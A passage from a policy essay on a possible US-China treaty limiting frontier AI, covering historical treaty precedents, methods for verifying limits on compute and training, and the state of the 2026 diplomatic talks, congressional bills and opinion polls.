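The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed, and a senior scientist who defected in 1989 told them much more about it. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had continued.

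This is probably the most worrying precedent for AI. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, just as a data centre that serves customers can look like one that trains a dangerous model. The Soviet government could not inspect other countries' laboratories either, so it had reason to think they were cheating too. The convention may still have discouraged other countries by making these weapons shameful, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most.

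Adding stronger checks later has proved difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says new duties would be hard to agree on today, even though the convention already provides a legal basis for them. Signing an AI treaty without inspections in the hope of adding them later would be risky.

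### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries, but not from developing countries, including China. The worst harm from climate change seemed decades away, and much of it would fall on poor countries and later generations. Drivers, factories and energy companies faced the costs immediately, and fossil fuels had no cheap substitute at the time.

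Governments could tell fairly well which countries were missing their Kyoto targets, because they could estimate emissions from fuel use. But they had no effective way to respond. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty. Barrett notes that Kyoto resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had nothing like its trade restrictions to discourage free-riders.

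The United States signed but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Its delegation had planned to hold emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore took charge and accepted a 7 per cent cut, although the Senate was clearly opposed. Battaglini and Harstad see this as an example of their theory, since Gore was preparing to run for president and only a Democratic victory was likely to save the treaty. But Gore had also campaigned on climate change for years, so he may have accepted the cut out of conviction.

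Canada's Liberal government promised to cut emissions by 6 per cent. The Conservatives who took power in 2006 ignored the target, and Canada withdrew when its emissions were more than 30 per cent above it. Japan met its target by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere while its own emissions rose.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Members must report their progress but have no legal duty to reach their targets. Newswise reports that in December 2018 negotiators again chose not to enforce compliance. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so the agreement has done little to hold US presidents to their predecessors' commitments.

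Kyoto demanded more than Paris but lost important members, while Paris has attracted more countries by demanding less, much as Barrett's theory would predict. The two treaties are also the best historical support for the view that governments neglect harm far in the future. But they don't separate the effect of delay from other causes of neglect, because most of the damage from any one country's emissions also falls on foreigners.

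### Withdrawal and expiry

Finke examined the exit terms of earlier agreements, including all of these except Kyoto. None of the agreements sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a single member can leave.

A treaty without an exit clause doesn't necessarily bind its members permanently. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave such a treaty if the members intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In narrow circumstances, a country can also leave because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke suggests this might apply to an AI treaty if a country outside it seemed likely to overtake the members.

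For that reason, Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Members could then respond before an outsider finished building one. Roughly seven in ten of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements are longer than four months, and MIRI's draft sets twelve. A long notice period gives the remaining members more time to react to a withdrawal, but it makes cautious governments less willing to join.

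Finke also proposes that the treaty's restrictions last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely continue. This might make the first deal easier to reach, since Fearon's theory suggests that governments bargain less fiercely over temporary terms. But developers could spend the final months preparing to race as soon as the restrictions ended.

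Another danger of a fixed period is that a treaty can expire with nothing to replace it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits. Russia had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same, but a promise like that is much easier to drop than a treaty.

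New START had a fixed end date, so its limits would end if the United States and Russia failed to agree on a new treaty while relations were bad, even if neither broke the treaty or withdrew from it. An AI treaty with a fixed end date would carry the same risk unless its restrictions continued until its members agreed on what should follow.

### How frontier AI compares

An AI treaty has one advantage over a climate treaty, because two countries, the United States and China, could settle most of the matter. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists some fears they share, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, which it describes as the most debated. That debate is a problem for a treaty against superintelligence, because the main reason to have one is to prevent loss of control.

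The other conditions are mostly less favourable, especially for limits on the two leading countries themselves:

| Condition that helped | Where it helped | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders believed the harm was real and close** | Montreal Protocol; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly. They accept some of the risks but disagree about loss of control. |
| **Only a few countries had to agree** | 1963 test ban; SALT | Yes, while the United States and China remain well ahead of everyone else. |
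| **Restraint was worthwhile even for a country acting alone** | Montreal Protocol | No, for most governments. |
| **A good substitute was available** | Montreal Protocol; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly. People could keep using existing models, but these wouldn't replace the advantage of being first. |
| **Countries that gave something up got something back** | Montreal Protocol; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not yet. Proposals include shared access to AI and its benefits. |
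| **The deal didn't lock in one rival's lead** | SALT | Not yet. A freeze today would favour the United States. |
| **Others could see cheating in time to respond** | 1963 test ban; SALT | Unproven. Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. |
| **Members could punish outsiders and cheats at a bearable cost** | Montreal Protocol; trade treaties | Partly. Withholding chips could hurt smaller countries, but the United States and China can both retaliate. |

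## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Treaty members can punish only the cheating they find out about. How hard it is to find depends on what the agreement limits.

A cap on total compute is the simplest limit to check, because inspectors need to know how many AI chips exist and who has them, but not what the chips are being used for. A limit on training is harder to check, because chips used for inference (running a finished model) can quickly be switched to training a new one. Inspectors must therefore be able to tell the two uses apart.

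A limit on automated research would be even harder to check. An AI system is doing inference whether it designs a better training method or plans a holiday, so inspectors would have to examine what it was working on. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that the experiments can be small. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and no human researchers. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the larger experiments that show whether an idea works at scale.

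*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the broadest assessment of what governments could verify. The researchers judge that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Their estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training across many small sites and that armies use AI for secret work. They expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain hard to verify.

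### The available methods

Each method leaves gaps, so most proposals combine several:

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declarations and sales records** | Chips missing from the official count | Purchases and total capacity | Usable now, with large gaps |
| **Satellites and power records** | Large undeclared data centres | Location and size | Usable now for large sites |
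| **On-site inspection** | Undeclared equipment and forbidden work | Potentially everything on the site | Usable now |
| **Sensors and network devices beside chips** | Training disguised as permitted work | The type of work, but little of its content | Laboratory tests and pilots |
| **Security features inside chips** | Which program and model a chip runs | Little, unless the chip has a flaw | Some exist; new ones would take years |
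| **Re-running samples of work** | False logs | Models and data, but only to a neutral computer | Pilots |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever the person knows | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
| **National intelligence** | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever spies find | In use now |

### Counting the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Governments with access to these companies' records could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

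Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think that investigators could trace much of the rest but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says existing estimates of the country's total compute are reliable only to within an order of magnitude. An agreement might need an amnesty for smuggled chips, because their owners have a reason to hide them even if they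 use them only for permitted work.

### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that classified such images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

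Those results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records could help inspectors find it, but they would need the utility's cooperation, and a government could generate its own power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the power range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

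A secret project could also spread its chips across many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming that inspectors never miss a site they visit. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 131 sites would require about 2,650 inspections a year. A run ten times larger with ten times as many sites would require 267. MIRI's draft treaty allows only twenty short-notice inspections a year in each country, so governments would have to do most of this work through routine domestic checks.

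More sites also mean more technicians, electricians and internet providers who might notice something odd. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together would make it highly unlikely that an illicit training project stayed secret. This conclusion seems more plausible for a private group than for a government that can silence its officials.

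### Inspecting declared sites

Inspection needs no new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But inspectors are expensive and can't watch every chip all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that the strictest form of AI auditing is not yet feasible. That form adds destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

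Compliance with some rules would be easy to check. Large training runs need chips in different racks to exchange data quickly, while running a model that answers questions in text requires much less data to move between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests slowing training by replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second, or 4,000 times less. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any customer's data. However, the chips could still do automated research.

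### Sensors and security features

Sensors could monitor AI chips continuously. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and built a detector to flag anything that differed from recordings of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of AI training instead, were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time, but one caught only 43 per cent of training when it was disguised in a way absent from those examples.

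Kimpson's detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. The test also used a small model and a cheat who did not adapt to the detector. If the operator corrupted the original recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to control the recording process.

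*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a test using power readings for a whole data centre detects even well-disguised training runs if they last long enough, because evidence accumulates during the run. But according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), power readings alone can fail to rule out substantial undeclared work on a declared machine.

Features inside the chips could provide more detail. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties see the result of a calculation without seeing each other's data. Harack and colleagues think new features would take several years to design and spread, while devices beside the chips might take only months of focused work. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have to trust that the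 other's chips had no hidden functions. Devices beside the chips can use older technology, so the two countries could manufacture them together.

### Re-running parts of a computation

An operator's logs may be false, so inspectors could repeat some of the work and compare the results. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this without giving a rival the model or the data:

1. A device in the data centre turns each piece of code or data into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string doesn't reveal the original, but the operator can't later substitute something else without changing it.
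2. The inspectors choose some of the work to check.
3. The operator sends the relevant code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the material matches the commitments, runs the tests and reports only whether the operator kept the rules.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network device for recording the traffic.

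Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1 per cent of a data centre's log entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however much work the data centre does. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the output of most inference on Nvidia chips can be reproduced exactly if the operator records the model, hardware and software settings. It estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking, even for a very large operator. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single forbidden job, and it can't reveal anything about undeclared chips.

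### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Whistleblowers can report activity that no sensor is in place to record. Governments could pay them for it, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does through a programme that has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent layers of verification. Three of them (whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence) need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are. The other three use chips, network devices and sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

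### Cost and time

In August 2026, IFP, an American policy research organisation, reported that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even by an optimistic count. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. Even $74 million would be a ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects this year. The industry therefore has enough money to fund the research, though a worldwide verification system would cost far more.

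Some verification pilots are under way. The engineering firm Amodo is building a system that re-runs work from a rack of H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures. Five years of serious effort starting now would end in late 2031, three years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

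### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Better technology won't help if governments refuse to let inspectors use it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections good enough to catch cheating can also weaken the inspected country by exposing its secrets. A deal can work only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

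Leaving out discounting, their condition for deterring a secret arms programme is:

> [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that inspectors detect it before it succeeds, S is what the cheat loses if the deal ends, G is what success is worth and k is the cost of trying. If S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting the programme to deter cheating when λ is 10 per cent, and 88 per cent when λ is 20 per cent.

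Suppose that any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating would reveal too many military secrets. A deal is then possible when λ is 10 per cent but not when it is 20 per cent. Faster AI progress could also rule out a deal, by making a secret project more likely to succeed before anyone noticed. If inspections revealed nothing but cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, because inspectors could be as thorough as necessary.

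In one of Coe and Vaynman's examples, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Fear of inspection may not have caused all of this arming, since other disputes might have prevented a deal anyway.

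### Data centres with military and commercial users

According to Coe and Vaynman, the danger of an inspection depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with what inspectors need to see. A data centre might run a public chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and an army's analysis of satellite photographs. An inspector looking for hidden training there might learn what the army was watching, how much computing power it had and where to attack it. If the agreement exempted the army's chips, they would be the obvious place to hide forbidden training.

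In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma for governments, which want to restrain costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also recommend research on containerised data centres, which an army could move to secret locations while monitoring continued. Until such methods work, an agreement may have to either leave some military computing unchecked or stop it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop it, which few armies would accept.

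The same inspection might also harm China more than the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for governments that conceal more, because inspectors have more to discover.

### How far a hidden project would lag

Some chips will probably stay hidden, so it matters what their owner could do with them. A rough calculation needs four assumptions:

- The leading declared project has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute.
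- One hidden project has all the undeclared compute, and its share stays constant.
- Both projects know the same algorithms and use the same fraction of their chips for training.
- A model's capability depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

The hidden project's lag is then:

> Lag in years = ln(leader's share / hidden share) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

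If the leading project has 10 per cent of the world's compute and a hidden project has an undeclared 1 per cent, the hidden project has a tenth as much as the leader. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader was at that level a year ago.

| Undeclared share of world compute | Lag if effective compute grows 10× a year | Lag if it grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 6 months | 13 months |
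| **1%** | 12 months | 25 months |
| **0.1%** | 24 months | 50 months |

The 3 per cent row matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute has been smuggled, though the smuggled chips belong to many owners. Threefold growth is roughly what better algorithms alone would provide, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

These lags apply to a pacing agreement such as Plan A, in which the leader keeps advancing. Under a halt, the leader stops, so a hidden project could close the gap. With 1 per cent of world compute, it would catch up in about 25 months if it could keep tripling the efficiency of its algorithms each year, and sooner if it also trained for longer. At the end of 2025, 1 per cent of world compute was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 75 minutes.

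These figures don't necessarily conflict with the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade, which is the time needed to set off runaway improvement in AI rather than to catch up with a declared project. But stealing a model could erase the lag at once, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Whether inspectors alone would be enough

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could check compliance without waiting for new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and computing records. Most companies already keep such records. The article accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets but argues that governments can easily steal those anyway.

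IFP disagrees about the technology, warning that without better tools, an attempt to pace AI could turn into a pause. Harack and colleagues think checks that rely on people can be set up quickly but are not well suited, on their own, to supporting an agreement.

Rivals may be able to steal commercial secrets anyway, which is some reason to worry less about letting inspectors see them. But theft takes effort and may fail, whereas invited inspectors would see everything, and the argument does little to reassure an army. Inspectors at known companies also can't find projects elsewhere. AI Frontiers proposes looking for those with chip records, satellite images and electricity data, all of which have gaps. IFP likewise expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments make a deal before the verification technology is ready.

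A temporary stop to large training runs could probably start with inspectors, slower network connections and spies, because such runs need many chips and leave many traces. Those measures would not be enough for a lasting limit on automated research. Inspectors would need other AI systems to read the enormous volume of work that automated researchers produced, and the research could continue on a cluster too small to find.

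## Whether Washington, Beijing and the firms would accept limits

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. By early December their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how powerful an AI system either country may build, and no wider international agreement sets such a limit.

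### The May and September summits

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the US and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former US officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weak points. American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed while President Biden was in office.

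The new AI talks between the US and China began in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The wording on AI differs slightly between the White House's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, and the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

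| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. The new dialogue is therefore not specifically about the kind of superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban.

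Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 17 November they had still not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

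AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The trade item mentions a $30 billion tariff arrangement, which shows that the two governments can write precise terms when they have settled them. The only figure in the AI item is the date of the next exchange.

### The November meeting

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, which would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models. Shared tests would help a later agreement, because governments can't limit dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure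 them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

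The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention an agreement on military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks use that phrase.

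Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue met in November, and neither has published any result from it. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced a session.

The military understanding, if China shares it, goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would require little change from either country, because few generals want to let a machine run a war. Compliance would also be very hard to check, and both countries could still train more powerful models. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and urged American laboratories to keep their lead.

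### China's position

If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a government that took Xi's phrase about human control literally would have to stop before building one. Beijing has not publicly drawn that conclusion, and a government that expects its engineers to solve the problem could keep using the phrase while continuing development.

China also says it wants international rules. In November its foreign ministry called for governments to cooperate on AI (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*, 2026). In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

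These efforts are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own models, because a new organisation could win Beijing friends and customers without slowing any Chinese laboratory. But China's statements leave room for an agreement and would make it awkward for Beijing to reject one in principle. A specific offer, such as a joint cap on training with inspections on both sides, would show much more about what China wants.

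### Trump's position

Trump's tone changed between September and November. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

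But Trump still opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bloomberg quoted him telling the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to Stan, Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

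A deal between the United States and China alone might avoid some of these objections. Kratsios rejects a "globalist scheme of control", which describes a UN regulator better than American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's data centres. A mutual limit would also meet Trump's condition about China more easily than American rules alone. However, MIRI's proposal to stop every country from building dangerous AI would need the kind of worldwide enforcement that Kratsios opposes.

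Export controls are another obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on AI chips again. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new rules would test the improvement in relations. American officials see no contradiction in asking China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips, but Chinese officials may see little reason to accept limits beyond those they already face.

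### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join too. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. The United States signed under Biden, but the convention binds only countries that ratify it. China took no part in the negotiations.

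The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban particular uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures".

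Its exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier AI:

- **National security.** Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
- **Defence.** The convention does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research.** It generally does not apply to systems that are still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

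The United States and China could both ratify the convention and still race to build more capable AI, because it sets no limit on compute or capability and its members monitor each other mainly through reports and meetings. The convention would clearly cover a court that used AI to sentence people, but a company that trained a far more capable model and used it only to design the next one would probably be mostly outside its scope.

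### The UN and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel produces reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither covers military AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

The panel could still help indirectly by persuading governments that the danger is real, though Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that its reports would have to be fairly specific.

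The AI summits that started at Bletchley have produced declarations but no treaty. They came closest to a limit in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. But each company would set that level for itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since written exceptions into their safety policies that apply if a rival is less careful.

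At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel** | No | Both agreed |
| **Understanding on military decisions** | No | Announced by the United States, absent from China's published account |
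| **Council of Europe convention** | Yes, for countries that ratify | US signed in 2024; China took no part in the negotiations |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | No | US voted against the panel's members |
| **New Delhi declaration** | No | Both endorsed it |

None of these instruments limits the development of frontier AI.

### Bills before Congress

American law could limit frontier AI before any treaty does. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have made three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

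| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing. It would also make developers liable for some harm to outsiders, so it addresses both competition between American firms and the costs they impose on others. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, only months before Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

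Passing a law of this kind before a treaty would make the treaty easier to carry out, because the government would already have a regulator and inspectors. It might also make an American offer more believable to China.

### What the firms ask for in private

The leaders of several AI firms have called for a slowdown, but the firms' lobbying is a better guide to what they would accept. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic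 promised to rewrite that part.

Amodei's November proposal was much stronger because it would let the government or licensed testers block training inside a company. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have thought in October that Congress would accept only a weak bill. The text its lobbyists support next year should show which explanation is better.

Other parts of the industry have spent heavily against strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes leaving AI regulation to individual US states, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI as a company endorsed the July statement on pacing, which supports preparing for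 a slowdown, even though its president funds opponents of tighter regulation.

### The Senate

A US president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. An AI treaty would therefore need votes from both parties, and a minority of senators who feared foreign inspectors or a loss of American leadership could stop it. Xi faces no comparable obstacle in China's legislature.

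A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties by asking for ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as Nixon did in 1972 for the SALT limits on missiles. A president can also make some agreements without Congress, but the next president could drop them just as easily.

Senate ratification doesn't ensure that the United States will stay in a treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 without a Senate vote. The American system therefore makes treaties hard to join but fairly easy to leave, nearly the opposite of what a present-biased government needs. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask for protections that don't depend on who wins the next US election.

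### What voters say

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. Earlier polls asked more specific questions:

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025** | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible |
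| **Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025** | 2,000 US adults | 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built |

These results may overstate the support for a binding limit. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the 64 per cent in its poll includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Neither question mentioned China or a treaty.

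Adding China to the question could raise or lower support, because some people might support a limit only if it also bound China, while others might oppose it because they didn't trust China to comply. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave several thousand registered voters arguments for and against various AI policies. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. That is encouraging for a treaty's supporters, but the respondents weren't considering a specific treaty that included American concessions.

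Politicians also care about how strongly voters feel. A senator who expects voters to overlook AI safety, as they overlooked disaster preparedness, has little reason to defy a well-funded opponent, whatever the polls show.

### Whether the channel leads to deeper commitments

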